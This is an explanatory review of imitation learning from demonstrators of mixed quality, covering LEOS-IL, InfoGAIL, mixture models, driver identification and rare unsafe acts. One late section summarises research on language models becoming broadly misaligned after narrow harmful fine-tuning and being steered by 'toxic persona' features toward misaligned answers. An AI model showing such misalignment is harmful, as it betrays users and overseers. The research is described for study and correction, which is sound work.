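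Choosing which actions to copy was harder, and precision, the share of pairs labelled good that were good, fell to between 43 and 79 percent. Part of this variation is due to chance. On the ant task, precision was 52 percent in the main experiment but 75 to 80 percent in runs that differed only in the number of expert queries, which affects only whether the labels are flipped.

In LEOS-IL's second stage, a new policy practises in the simulator and earns a reward of −ln(1 − f) for each action. Between rounds of practice, the method retrains the scores, treating the new policy's behaviour as bad, and relabels the recordings, counting the top-scoring fraction k as good. After this stage, precision in the narrow test was between 88 and 99.9 percent.

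| Task and spread of αᵢ | Cloning | ILEED | LEOS-IL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, 0.1–0.9 | 1,342 | 1,428 | 6,085 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.1–0.9 | 2,318 | 1,526 | 8,751 |
| Swimmer, 0.1–0.9 | 21 | 17 | 305 |
| Walker2d, 0.1–0.9 | 308 | 440 | 3,959 |
| Ant, 0.05–0.15 | 1,473 | 1,377 | 5,932 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.05–0.15 | 3,754 | 3,768 | 7,335 |
| Swimmer, 0.05–0.15 | 28 | 34 | 195 |
| Walker2d, 0.05–0.15 | 437 | 605 | 2,962 |

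*Average reward of the learned policies, from Pan and colleagues.*

On the ant task, the good policy scored 6,766 and the bad one 1,266, so LEOS-IL came close to the good policy while cloning and ILEED stayed near the bad one. On HalfCheetah, plain cloning did worse with better data. It scored 3,754 when a tenth of the pairs were good and 2,318 when half were, while the bad policy alone scored 4,030. Guo and colleagues found a similar drop in performance from mixing operators.

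ILEED beat cloning in five of the eight comparisons, mostly by less than the variation between runs. Beliaev and colleagues report that ILEED outperformed competing methods in 21 of 23 settings in their own tests, which included human robot operators and chess players. The contrast is consistent with the objection that ILEED can handle only random errors, but the evidence is confounded because LEOS-IL practised for three million steps, while ILEED and cloning learned from recordings alone. The table also averages the last five saved versions of each policy, so it doesn't show the best that ILEED or cloning could do. On Swimmer with the wide spread, the best version of ILEED's policy scored 345 and the best clone scored 329, both above LEOS-IL's 305, but picking out those versions would have required the true reward.

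A better control for practice is GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), which practises until a classifier can hardly tell its behaviour from the demonstrations. On the ant task with the wide spread, GAIL scored 1,387 when trained on all the pairs and 5,660 when trained only on the good ones. Most of LEOS-IL's advantage on this task must therefore come from sorting the pairs rather than from practice.

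Knowing which demonstrator produced each recording appears to matter for separating good behaviour from bad. *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations* (2020) also separates the two by training a classifier on its own provisional labels, but it treats the recordings as a single mixture and, according to Pan and colleagues, needs most of the behaviour to be good. In their tests at least half the pairs were bad, and the method scored only 102 on the same task.

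### How much the demonstrators must differ

In the wide test, the most expert of the six demonstrators supplied 30 percent of the good pairs and 3 percent of the bad ones. In the narrow test, the figures were 25 and 16 percent, so that demonstrator's identity is a much weaker indicator of a pair's quality.

Scott and Zhang (2020), in *Learning from Label Proportions*, work out what this costs in data. For two groups of n examples each, whose proportions of positives are known and differ by Δ, their bound on a classifier's estimation error shrinks in proportion to

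1 / (Δ√n)

Two demonstrators at 0.9 and 0.1 have a gap of 0.8, while two at 0.15 and 0.05 have a gap of only 0.1 and would need 64 times as much data for the same guarantee. A company that has trained all its operators to the same standard, high or low, would find it hard to sort their actions by this method.

The settings also matter more when the demonstrators are similar. On the ant task with the wide spread, any value of α′ from 0.3 to 0.8 gave about 99.9 percent accuracy. With the narrow spread, α′ = 0.4 made the network label every pair as bad, and α′ = 0.6 reduced its accuracy to 20 percent.

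Pan and colleagues also set k, the fraction of pairs to relabel as good, to the true average proportion of good pairs, which was 0.5 in the wide test and 0.1 in the narrow one. Nobody would know this proportion for real recordings, and using it probably explains much of the improvement in the second stage. On the ant task, the first stage had labelled about 5,900 pairs good when only 3,000 were, so precision could not have risen much above 51 percent without a smaller selection. Setting k to 0.1 limited the selection to exactly 3,000. The experiments don't show how much of the gain came from practice and how much from knowing how many good pairs to look for.

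Guessing k too low is much safer than guessing it too high. In the narrow test on the ant task, halving k to 0.05 left the reward almost unchanged at 5,888, but raising k to 0.15 cut the reward to 3,663, and raising it to 0.2 cut the reward to 1,757.

### From mixed recordings to real people

The simulated demonstrators fit the model because the experimenters built them from two policies, but real drivers may have several bad habits that don't always occur together. With a single bad policy, tailgating and rolling through stop signs occur in the same ratio in everyone's bad driving, so the model can't represent a driver who tailgates but always stops. Roberts and colleagues show that more than two classes can be recovered from the sources, up to a relabelling of the classes. This requires at least as many sources as classes, proportions that vary independently enough between sources, and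 knowing the number of classes in advance. LEOS-IL has only two classes, so it would have to place all the differences between drivers on one scale.

Pan and colleagues further assume that some recorded pairs are certainly good and some certainly bad. Without this assumption, different combinations of policies and proportions could explain the same data. Suppose the good policy stops at 95 percent of stop signs and the bad one at 20 percent. Driver A, whose proportion of good-policy behavior is α = 0.9, then stops 87.5 percent of the time, and driver B, with α = 0.3, stops 42.5 percent of the time. The drivers would stop at the same rates if the good policy always stopped, the bad one never did, and the proportions were 0.875 and 0.425.

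*Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2013) studies this ambiguity for two mixtures of two unknown sources. It proves that, except for the label swap, there is exactly one solution in which neither source contains any of the other, and that this solution puts the sources as far apart as the data allow. In the example, the solution is one policy that always stops and one that never stops. LEOS-IL's counting step gives the same answer, because it counts every stop as good and every roll as bad. The drivers are still ranked correctly, but the estimates misstate how often each follows the good policy.

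The scores can also reflect where people were rather than what they did there, because each of the two components includes both the states its policy visits and the actions it takes. If the good policy never gets into a skid, every pair recorded in a skid must have come from the bad policy, so f is zero even for a perfect recovery. Filtering by these scores would discard the only examples of how to regain control.

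Real demonstrators differ in ways that the simulations left out. Pan and colleagues argue that their method, unlike ILEED, doesn't require every demonstrator to cover all the states. That holds if the uneven coverage comes from the two shared policies. But if three drivers work mostly on motorways and three mostly in villages, the network can best predict the driver by scoring the type of road, and could end up rating motorway driving as "good". Different cameras or robot arms could cause the same error. Recording everyone on the same routes and with the same equipment would remove some of these clues, as would giving the network less information about the surroundings, though whether someone is driving safely often depends on those surroundings.

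Drivers who never vary also cause a problem. If A always follows the good policy and B always follows the bad one, the conversion formula reduces to p = f, and the score is the probability that A was driving. Everything peculiar to A then counts as good, including habits unrelated to safety. Having many drivers who share the two policies would help, because A's quirks would no longer distinguish good driving from bad.

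### A careful policy and a reckless one

Suppose the two shared policies are both competent, but one is careful and the other reckless. The loss doesn't refer to success or safety, so LEOS-IL could separate them just as it separates good from bad. A driver's αᵢ would be the proportion of careful driving or, if the two policies were swapped, of reckless driving. The question put to the expert would determine which policy counts as good. An expert asked which action gets the car to its destination sooner would choose rolling through, while one asked which is safer would choose stopping.

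This makes the method more promising for safety than its name suggests. Unlike methods that favour the larger group, it does not need careful drivers to be in the majority. It also does not take the more regular driver as the standard, which ILEED can do. In the narrow test, it found the good pairs even though nine in ten pairs were bad.

But five answers are weak evidence that the two groups differ in safety at all. If the method had separated motorway from village driving, the expert would probably approve of some pairs in each group, and the majority rule would still label one group good. Agreement among the answers would be some evidence of a difference in safety. However, if the group labels had nothing to do with safety and each matched the expert's view half the time, all five answers would still favour the same group one time in 16. A larger set of safety labels could test this properly.

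The practice stage could also distort careful driving. An act that both policies perform equally often has f = 0.5 and earns a reward of 0.69, while an act that the network assigns a 99 percent probability of coming from the careful policy earns 4.6. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a policy may therefore concentrate on a few highly scored pairs, and their proof that practice recovers the good policy assumes a condition that rules this out. If that condition doesn't hold, a car might earn more by waiting at the stop line than by crossing the junction when the road is clear. Retraining the scores on the car's own behaviour should discourage this, but the proof doesn't cover that step.

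## Grouping demonstrations when identity is unknown

LEOS-IL learns from recordings labeled with the demonstrator's name, but some datasets have no names, and sometimes several operators share a login. A name can also be too coarse a label, because the same person may drive carefully with a child in the car and recklessly when alone. In all these cases, a model can group the recordings by how the person acted, much as some crowd-worker models cluster workers, and clone a separate policy from each group.

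### Mixtures of policies

Suppose K unknown policies produced the recordings, one policy per recording, and let wₖ be the share that came from policy k. EM can fit this mixture much as it fits the Dawid–Skene model. The E-step computes the probability that recording n came from policy k:

rₙ(k) ∝ wₖ · Πₜ πₖ(aₜ | sₜ)

The product runs over the recording's time steps. How the car or robot responds to an action doesn't depend on the policy, so that part of the probability cancels. The M-step refits each policy by behavioural cloning, weighting recording n by rₙ(k), and sets wₖ to the average of rₙ(k) over all recordings.

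For example, suppose two policies are equally common, a careful one that stops at 90 percent of stop signs and a reckless one that stops at 10 percent. A recording of a single stop has a 90 percent chance of coming from the careful policy. If a recording shows four stops and one failure to stop, the odds that it came from the careful policy are 9³, or 729 to 1.

Short recordings can make the groups impossible to find. If each recording covers one junction, only the overall stopping rate can be estimated, and a rate of 50 percent fits a single policy that stops half the time as well as it fits the two policies above. A second junction adds one more number, the share of recordings in which the driver did the same thing twice. The model has three unknowns (the two groups' stopping rates and the share of recordings from one group), so each recording must cover at least three junctions. Names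 help because each driver's short recordings can be joined into one long one.

### InfoGAIL

Li, Song and Ermon (2017), in *InfoGAIL*, find groups by extending GAIL, which learns by practising against a classifier. Their policy π(a | s, c) has an extra input c, a code that the algorithm draws at random before each run and keeps fixed until the end. Plain GAIL could ignore the code, so Li and colleagues train a second network, Q, to guess the code from the behaviour, and reward the policy when the guess is easy. The extra term in the objective is

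L = E[log Q(c | τ)] + H(c)

where τ is the run and H(c) is the code's entropy, which is ln 2, or 0.69, for two equally likely codes. L is a lower bound on the mutual information between code and run, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. If the behaviour doesn't depend on the code, Q can do no better than a probability of 0.5 and L is zero. If Q gives the right code a probability of 0.9, L is 0.59. In practice Q judges single state–action pairs, because whole runs would cost too much to process.

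One test used 80 short recordings of people overtaking another car on the left or the right in a racing simulator. The policy received camera images and the car's velocity, damage and last two actions. Without labels for the passing side, Q sorted 81.9 percent of the state–action pairs correctly. K-means, a standard method that groups points by distance, sorted 55.4 percent correctly, barely above chance, and a neural network trained on the correct labels reached 90.8 percent. Plain GAIL blended the two manoeuvres. It passed on the right and then swung suddenly to the left, apparently because its classifier also assessed moments one at a time and the swing resembled moments from the left-hand passes.

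Li and colleagues tested their method under favourable conditions, using a manoeuvre with two distinct forms and setting two equally likely codes. The groups were ways of overtaking rather than people, so one driver's demonstrations could fall into both. As with the label swap, the numbering is arbitrary, so the code for passing on the left in one training run may mean passing on the right in the next.

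Equal shares would make a rare habit harder to find. Suppose 5 percent of recordings are reckless and each of two codes has to produce half of the behaviour. Even if one code covers all the reckless driving, it must also cover ordinary driving equal to 45 percent of the data, so only a tenth of its runs would be reckless.

### How much behaviour reveals about the person

Removing names often fails to hide who made a recording. In *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a network to turn each chess game into a list of 512 numbers, placing one player's games close together and different players' games far apart. Given 100 games by an unknown player and 100 by each of 2,844 candidates, the network picked the right player 98 percent of the time. Memorised openings explain much of this accuracy, since a simple comparison of opening moves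 scored 93 percent. But when the researchers left out the first 14 moves, the network still scored 86 percent, while the simple comparison fell to 24 percent.

Differences in skill don't explain the result either, because the network identified 92.6 percent of players in a narrow band of ratings around 1900. Its accuracy was lower with 41,184 candidates, at 54 percent, and among 2,157 top players, at 31 percent. In *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale*, Omi, Caccia and colleagues (2025) later reached 94.4 percent among 47,864 players, with the openings included, and 86.7 percent among 2,000 players of Rocket League, a video game of football played with cars.

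A car's sensor data can also identify its driver. Enev, Takakuwa and colleagues recorded 15 people driving the same car around the same 50-mile loop for *Automobile Driver Fingerprinting* (2016). Their classifiers identified every driver when trained on 90 percent of the sensor data. Using the brake pedal alone, they reached 87 percent accuracy with 15 minutes of training data per driver.

Tests of driver identification can partly measure how recognisable the day was. *TEMPEST* (Musgrove, Powers and colleagues, 2026) used data from ten drivers who each made four drives. When moments from the same drive appeared in both the training and test data, the network identified the driver correctly 99.99 percent of the time. When the researchers held out a whole drive, its accuracy fell to between 41 and 66 percent, and an older method's fell to between 17 and 37 percent. Guessing would give 10 percent.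 The networks had presumably learned the traffic or the weather as well as the driver. The paper's best realistic figure, 91.7 percent among 45 truck drivers, comes from people who made only one drive each, so it can't separate the effect of the driver from that of the day.

When names are missing, a developer could still use a network trained on people whose names are known to group the recordings by similarity, and LEOS-IL could treat each group as a demonstrator. Some groups would correspond to days rather than people, and some people would be split into two groups. For example, when McIlroy-Young and colleagues split individual chess players' games by whether the player opened with the king's pawn or the queen's pawn, one player's two sets of games were, on average, as far apart as the games of two different players.

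### What the groups stand for

A mixture model divides the recordings in whichever way best predicts the recorded actions, and that division may have nothing to do with safety. Suppose each recording is a half-hour trip with ten actions per second, or 18,000 in total. Brisk and relaxed drivers differ slightly in nearly everything they do, so each action might add 0.01 on average to the log-odds of the correct group, for a total of 180 over the trip. If careful and reckless drivers differ only at stop signs, where they stop 90 and 10 percent of the time respectively, each stop sign adds 1.76 on average, and five add 8.8. A model with two groups will therefore sort the trips by pace, and each group will contain both careful and reckless drivers.

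Handedness, the route or the type of hand controller could determine the groups in the same way. Safety determines them only if it affects many of the recorded variables, for instance if drivers who roll through stop signs also accelerate, steer and follow other cars differently. An analyst could instead fit the model only to data from approaches to stop signs, but would have to know beforehand that stop signs matter.

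*Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) compares posts by five language models that played a range of assigned characters. The paper averages word use for each pairing of model and character, then finds the most similar other pairing. That pairing had the same model and a different character 92 percent of the time. Yet a classifier trained on the characters' labels identified the right one of 43 in 32.6 percent of cases, compared with 2.3 percent for guessing. The posts did contain evidence of the character, but grouping them by similarity would have missed it.

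The groups may also reflect a personal characteristic such as gender. *A Critical Roadmap to Driver Authentication via CAN Bus* (2025) describes a study of 19 people who drove the same car on the same route in London. The men's speed and acceleration fluctuated more than the women's. A developer who found two groups in such data and discarded the more erratic one might mostly be discarding men, without knowing whether they drove less safely. Crash records can help show which groups are riskier, but crashes are rare.

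### Choosing the number of groups

More groups always fit the recordings at least as well, so analysts charge the model for each one. A common rule, the Bayesian information criterion, accepts p extra parameters only if they raise the log-likelihood by more than

(p/2) ln N

where N is the number of recordings. Another approach is to keep the number of groups that best predicts recordings left out of the fitting.

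Both rules tend to merge a small unsafe group into a large one. Suppose there are 1,000 recordings of five junctions each, and 20 come from the reckless policy. Adding a separate reckless group raises the log-likelihood by about 78. If each policy is just a stopping rate, the extra group needs two parameters, and the rule that penalizes parameters keeps it because the penalty is only 7. If the extra group needs 1,000 parameters, still tiny for a neural network, the penalty is about 3,450 and the rule drops the group. With the same 2 percent share, the rule would keep the group only at about 72,000 recordings or more. Predicting left-out recordings leads to a similar result, because 20 recordings are too few to train a good separate policy.

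After the merger, the single remaining policy rolls through 11.6 percent of stop signs instead of 10 percent, a change few people would notice. Allowing more groups doesn't necessarily help, since the model may use the extra ones to capture differences in pace or route within the majority.

### Policies that see recent history

A policy can learn to distinguish demonstrators without anyone asking it to. Many current policies receive a stretch of recent history as well as the present state. When such a policy is trained on pooled data, its best fit is

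π(aₜ | history) = Σᵢ p(i | history) πᵢ(aₜ | sₜ)

This is the pooled policy, except that the weights now depend on everything the demonstrator has done so far. If half the recordings come from the careful policy and half from the reckless one, the clone rolls through its first stop sign half the time. After rolling through one stop sign, it has an 82 percent chance of rolling through the next, and after rolling through three, a 90 percent chance.

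This stops the clone from starting a manoeuvre in one person's style and finishing it in another's. But the clone's own actions are part of its history, so a reckless action chosen by chance at the first junction can lead it to imitate a reckless driver for the rest of the trip. A human could cause the same problem by driving recklessly for ten minutes before handing over control.

The history is misleading when demonstrators knew something the policy doesn't. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog, and an expert who has been told which is which. In the recordings, the expert always opens the box with the prize. A clone without the expert's information chooses a box at random, then predicts a prize with 100 percent probability because every recorded choice was followed by one.

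Their second example uses a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The expert knows the best arm and pulls it 60 percent of the time, and each of the others 10 percent. Let θ be the best arm, a the arm pulled and o the result. Standard prediction updates the probability of θ by

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The middle factor is legitimate when the expert did the pulling, since the choice reflects knowledge. When the clone pulled the arm, the choice is no evidence and the factor should go:

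P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

Suppose the clone pulls arm 3 first and gets nothing. The first formula still raises the probability that arm 3 is best from 20 to 33 percent, while the second lowers it to 8 percent. In one of Ortega and colleagues' simulations with the first formula, the clone pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, won five times and never tried the best arm.

*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of drivers who slow down for invisible ice because they have heard the forecast. A car trained on recordings of their driving doesn't have the forecast, and may treat its own high speed as evidence that there is no ice.

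To correct this, they first let the clone practise. Its actions during practice don't depend on the hidden fact, so a network can learn to infer that fact solely from how the world responds. They then run this network on the experts' recordings and train a policy that takes the inferred fact as an input. On three simulated control tasks, the method clearly outperformed plain cloning with memory. It matched DAgger, which asks the expert what to do in situations the clone reaches, on two tasks and came close on the third.

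The correction works only if the hidden fact affects how the world responds, as ice on the road does. A driver's carelessness doesn't change the road's grip, so in the corrected formula the probabilities of careful and reckless stay at their starting values. The policy then averages over the demonstrators again at every step, as the plain pooled policy does. Removing the clone's own actions from the evidence would stop it from becoming more reckless because of its earlier reckless actions, but it would also stop it from following one careful person consistently.

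Ortega and colleagues point out that more recordings of the same kind won't solve the problem, because the hidden fact is missing from all of them. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) describes policies that stick to their own first choice, and finds the effect so sensitive to task details that it is hard to predict. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) still lists related failures as a continuing risk, including cars that stay stopped because stopped cars in the recordings usually stayed stopped.

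### Types of author in language models

Language models are policies cloned from a huge number of mostly unlabelled writers, so they are the largest test of whether a network groups its demonstrators by itself. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose that truthful writers share features such as a formal style, and that a model infers from the context whether the text it is continuing comes from a truthful or an untruthful kind of writer. They call each kind a persona.

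The test of this idea used questions that invite common misconceptions. A simple classifier, given the model's internal activations after the question but before any answer, predicted whether the answer would be truthful with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of about 65 percent. Fine-tuning the model on truthful answers raised its rate of truthful answers to unrelated questions from 39 to 74 percent, and fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 10 percent. Some of the gain may have come from the choice of questions, since "no" is often the right answer. On a different set of misconceptions, fine-tuning on truthful answers made little difference (54 to 59 percent), though fine-tuning on false answers still reduced truthfulness.

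Joshi and colleagues also trained small models on arithmetic by invented agents. Each operator had a true and a false meaning, and each agent tended to use one or the other. When the same agents were truthful about every operator, the researchers could detect from a model's activations whether its answer would be true, even for operators not used to train their detector. Detection was harder when each agent was truthful about a different set of operators. LEOS-IL depends on a similar pattern in drivers' habits.

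OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studies how training a model on one narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in general. The researchers found a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a "toxic persona". The model behaved worse when they strengthened this direction and better when they suppressed it. Training on a small amount of harmless data also reversed the damage.

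Later work traces these personas to the original training text. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts the persona directions from a model before any harmful fine-tuning. For *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues searched a million web documents for the source of such features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Strengthening a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), models fine-tuned on stories about human characters picked up the characters' habits, although the stories gave no direct evidence about how an AI assistant should behave.

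If driving policies form similar groups, a few recordings of one bad habit could move a policy towards everything else that reckless drivers do. The experiments on language models make this plausible but don't test it for cars or robots.

### Choosing a group or deleting the others

Once a developer has decided which group to copy, they can either delete the other groups' recordings and clone what remains, or train on all the recordings with the group as an input, then fix that input to the chosen group when the policy runs. The two methods would give the same policy with unlimited data covering every situation, but they differ with real data because a policy trained on all the recordings can learn what the groups have in common.

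Omi and colleagues' chess model does this for individual players. It adds 32 small modules, shared by all players, to a network trained on everyone. Each player also has a style vector, a set of 256 numbers that determines how strongly each module acts. The model predicted 59.0 percent of players' moves, compared with 54.4 percent for the network that ignores identity, though the modules also made it larger. A new player needs only a new style vector, which the researchers fitted from 100 games.

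Omi and colleagues also adjusted players' styles. They averaged the style vectors of players who scored high on a trait, such as the danger to the king in their positions, and subtracted the average over all players. Adding the difference to the vectors of 2,000 other players strengthened that trait and had modest effects on other traits. A developer might make a driving policy more cautious the same way, but would first need a measure of caution to identify the cautious drivers.

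Training a policy on all drivers and conditioning it on the careful group is most useful in situations where that group left few recordings, such as skids. A policy cloned only from careful drivers has little data for these situations, while one trained on all drivers can also learn from reckless drivers who regained control. It may also learn their bad habits in these situations, because there are few careful recordings to offset them.

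Deletion protects better against unsafe behaviour returning, because a conditioned policy still contains the reckless one and a wrong setting could bring it back. Later training may not remove it. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds that persona directions from early in a language model's training still steer it after the later stages meant to shape its behaviour. Neither approach corrects a bad grouping, so if a tenth of the recordings in the "careful" group are reckless, both policies will copy them.

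Ortega and colleagues' analysis of goals implies that conditioning a policy on a good result is riskier than conditioning it on a type of driver. Some drivers overtake before a bend because they can see over the hedge that the road is clear, and their trips end safely. A policy conditioned on "trips that ended safely" could overtake there too, even though it can't see over the hedge.

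## When unsafe behaviour is rare

A few junctions are enough to identify a driver who rolls through nine in ten stop signs. But drivers who run red lights too often still stop at nearly all of them, so their recordings may contain no violations, and a model that compares people by their actions has almost no evidence to distinguish them from safe drivers.

### One violation in a hundred episodes

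Suppose careful people commit a violation in 1 of 1,000 episodes and unsafe people in 1 of 100, where an episode could be one approach to a traffic light or one robot demonstration. Robomimic's operators each recorded 50 demonstrations per task. An unsafe person has about a 61 percent chance (0.99^50) of committing no violation in 50 episodes. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one violation, we would have to record about 300 episodes from that person.

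A single violation doesn't prove much either, since careful people commit them too. It multiplies the odds that the person is unsafe by 10, while each clean episode multiplies them by 0.99/0.999, or 0.991. On average, an episode from an unsafe person raises the log-odds by

0.01 ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 ln(0.99/0.999) ≈ 0.014

in units called nats. Multiplying the odds by 20 takes ln 20, or about 3.0 nats, and therefore some 210 episodes. If 1 person in 20 is unsafe, the odds start at 1 to 19, so all those episodes only raise the probability to about one half.

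Now take 1,000 people with 50 episodes each, of whom 50 are unsafe.

| Violations in 50 episodes | Unsafe people | Careful people | Chance that such a person is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 903.6 | 3% |
| One | 15.3 | 45.2 | 25% |
| Two or more | 4.5 | 1.1 | 80% |

*Expected numbers of people in the example.*

Flagging everyone with a violation marks about 66 people, of whom about 20 are unsafe and 46 are careful. It misses the other 30 unsafe people. Requiring a second violation makes the flags more reliable but misses 45 of the 50 unsafe people.

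Collecting more episodes from each person helps only if the threshold for flagging someone also rises. With 300 episodes each, flagging everyone with a violation would mark about 294 people, of whom only 48 are unsafe, because careful people also have more chances to slip. Flagging only people with at least three violations would mark about 32, of whom 29 are unsafe, but it would still miss 21 unsafe people.

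These figures assume that someone can recognise a violation. Without labels, a model could still search for rare acts that the same people repeat. In this population, we expect 5.6 people to commit the violation at least twice, compared with 2.5 if everyone had the same average rate. But suppose the recordings also contain 1,000 kinds of harmless act, such as adjusting a mirror at a particular bend, each as rare as the violation and unrelated to who is driving. For about 40 of these, six or more people would repeat the act by chance alone, so repetition would not be enough to pick out the violation.

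### Why the likelihood favours frequent differences

A mixture model may sort trips by pace rather than by safety because pace shows in far more of the actions. The rarer the unsafe act, the less it counts. If members of one group perform an act with a small probability p and members of the other with a small probability q, an episode from the first group contributes on average about

p ln(p/q) − (p − q)

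nats towards telling them apart. Making the act ten times rarer in both groups cuts this to a tenth. By comparison, suppose relaxed drivers choose the left of two equivalent lanes 55 percent of the time and brisk drivers 45 percent. One such choice per episode contributes 0.020 nats, more than the 0.014 from a tenfold difference in violations.

An analyst who knows which event to count can at least ignore such harmless differences. In *Learning Populations of Parameters*, Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017) studied what can be learned about a population from such counts when there are too few observations to judge any individual. Suppose, in one of their examples, that each coin in a large set is tossed twice. If a quarter of the coins land heads twice, a quarter land tails twice and the rest land once on each side, then nearly all the coins must be close to fair, although two tosses say little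 about any one coin. Similarly, an analyst might learn that one driver in twenty is unsafe without learning which drivers are unsafe.

Tian and colleagues prove that, with t observations per person, no method can guarantee an average error below 1/(4t) in the population's estimated rates, however many people there are. They measure the error after sorting the estimated and true rates by size. At 50 episodes per person the limit is 0.005, while our mixed population differs by only 0.0009 on the same scale from one in which everyone has the same average rate. The limit describes the worst possible population, and rates near zero may be easier to estimate, but the general guarantee is too coarse to distinguish these two populations.

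Maximum likelihood is close to the best method available. Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, prove that its error is within a constant factor of the optimum when there are many more people than observations per person. They also show that it amounts to choosing the population that minimises

Σ hₛ ln(hₛ / Eₛ)

where hₛ is the share of people observed to commit s violations and Eₛ is the share that the population would produce on average. Each term carries the weight hₛ, so the common outcomes dominate. In the example, 93.4 percent of people commit no violation, 6.1 percent commit one and 0.6 percent commit more. A single group with the average rate already predicts shares of 93.0, 6.8 and 0.2 percent.

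For 1,000 people, splitting the single group into the two correct ones raises the log-likelihood by about 2.6. The second group adds two parameters, its size and its violation rate, so the Bayesian information criterion favours the split only if the gain exceeds 6.9. The criterion would therefore keep everyone in one group, even though the analyst is counting the right event. Reversing this result would take about 3,100 people.

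Even then, the size of the unsafe group would be hard to estimate. If 10 percent of people committed 5.5 violations per 1,000 episodes, instead of 5 percent committing 10, the overall rate would be the same. The expected number of people with repeated violations would fall from 5.6 to 4.2, but random variation could easily obscure that difference in a sample of 1,000 people.

### Small groups among outliers

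Some statistical methods can find a small group without a model of the rest. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) assumes that a fraction α of the data comes from the source of interest and that the rest could be anything. As with Steinhardt and colleagues' crowd workers, when α is one half or less, we can't tell from the data alone which group to trust. A list-decodable method therefore returns a short list of answers, at least one of which is accurate. For a mean, the list has about 1/α entries, or about 20 if we treat the unsafe 5 percent as the source of interest.

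A small group also has to stand further apart from the others. Ignoring logarithmic factors, Charikar and colleagues can separate groups whose means differ by about

σ / √α

where σ bounds the spread within each group and α is the share of the smallest. If the two groups are equally large, this comes to 1.4σ. If one group makes up 5 percent, it is 4.5σ. In our example, an unsafe person's observed violation rate over 50 episodes has a standard deviation of 0.014, and the true rates of the two groups differ by 0.009, or only 0.64 standard deviations. Averaging over more episodes reduces the spread, but the gap reaches 4.5 standard deviations only after about 2,400 episodes per person. This is a rough figure because it takes the unstated constant to be one, and a method designed for rare events might manage with fewer. Still, it is more than ten times the 210 episodes that suffice to multiply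 the odds by 20 when we know both rates in advance.

Outliers make matters worse, because a few broken cameras or confused beginners can form clusters of their own. Dmitriev, Buhai and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Mixture Learning when Outliers Overwhelm Small Groups*, show that a method which must find k genuine groups may need a list of at least

k + ε/w

candidates, where ε is the share of outliers and w is the share of the smallest genuine group. Suppose 85 percent of recordings come from careful people, 5 percent from unsafe people and 10 percent from assorted outliers. The list then needs at least 2 + 0.10/0.05 = 4 entries, since the outliers could imitate two more groups the size of the unsafe one. A developer who asked for exactly two groups could lose the unsafe one altogether.

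Charikar and colleagues' second approach, semi-verified learning, uses a small set of checked data to choose from the list. Roughly log m checked examples are enough to choose among m candidates, so a handful might do for 20. But those examples have to come from the group of interest. Someone who inspected our population's episodes at random would find about one violation per 690 episodes, and two-thirds of those violations would be by careful people.

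The checked examples also can't improve the candidates. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that earlier algorithms could produce only low-accuracy lists, so the final answer was inaccurate even when the checked examples were used to pick the right entry. Similar trouble arises when the good group is the small one, as in the simulations where LEOS-IL's precision dropped.

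### Measured rates in robots and cars

Few studies of robot demonstrations report how many were unsafe, but *How Should We Teach Robots?* (Vanc, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) does. In the study, eight people taught a robot arm to pick up a peg, touch a point with a probe and wrap a cable. Each person taught in three ways: by guiding the arm by hand, with a joystick and with hand gestures. The researchers judged about 4 percent of the 168 demonstrations unsafe, meaning that replaying them could damage the robot or the board it was working on.

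That is about seven demonstrations, or fewer than one per person. Each participant gave 21, so even if all eight had the same 4 percent risk on each demonstration, we would expect three or four of them to have no unsafe demonstrations. We therefore can't tell from these counts who is unsafe. Most of the participants were also new to at least one of the teaching methods, so some of the unsafe demonstrations may reflect inexperience rather than habit. The rate among trained operators could be very different.

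Research on driving has far more data. The Second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2) put cameras and sensors in the cars of more than 3,000 American volunteers and recorded their everyday driving. *Behavior-based Predictive Safety Analytics* (Engström, Miller and colleagues, 2019) calculated the rate of crashes and near-crashes per mile for 1,809 of these drivers over three months. A near-crash is an incident in which only a rapid manoeuvre prevents a crash. The study found that 25.4 percent of drivers accounted for 80 percent of the total rate, and classed these drivers as high-risk.

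Some of the concentration of events among a few drivers would appear even if everyone were equally safe, because over a short period some drivers have more events by chance. In the next three months, 40 percent of the high-risk drivers were high-risk again, while 18 percent of the others became high-risk, so drivers differ in a lasting way. However, a developer who excluded the high-risk group after the first three months would mostly have excluded drivers who were not high-risk in the next three.

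The totals for the whole programme also suggest real differences in risk between drivers. *Crashing Left vs. Right* reports 1,465 crashes and 2,272 near-crashes among 3,545 participants, slightly more than one event per person on average. If everyone had faced the same risk, about 35 percent would have had no event, but 51 percent had none. Part of the excess could come from some people driving less or leaving the study early.

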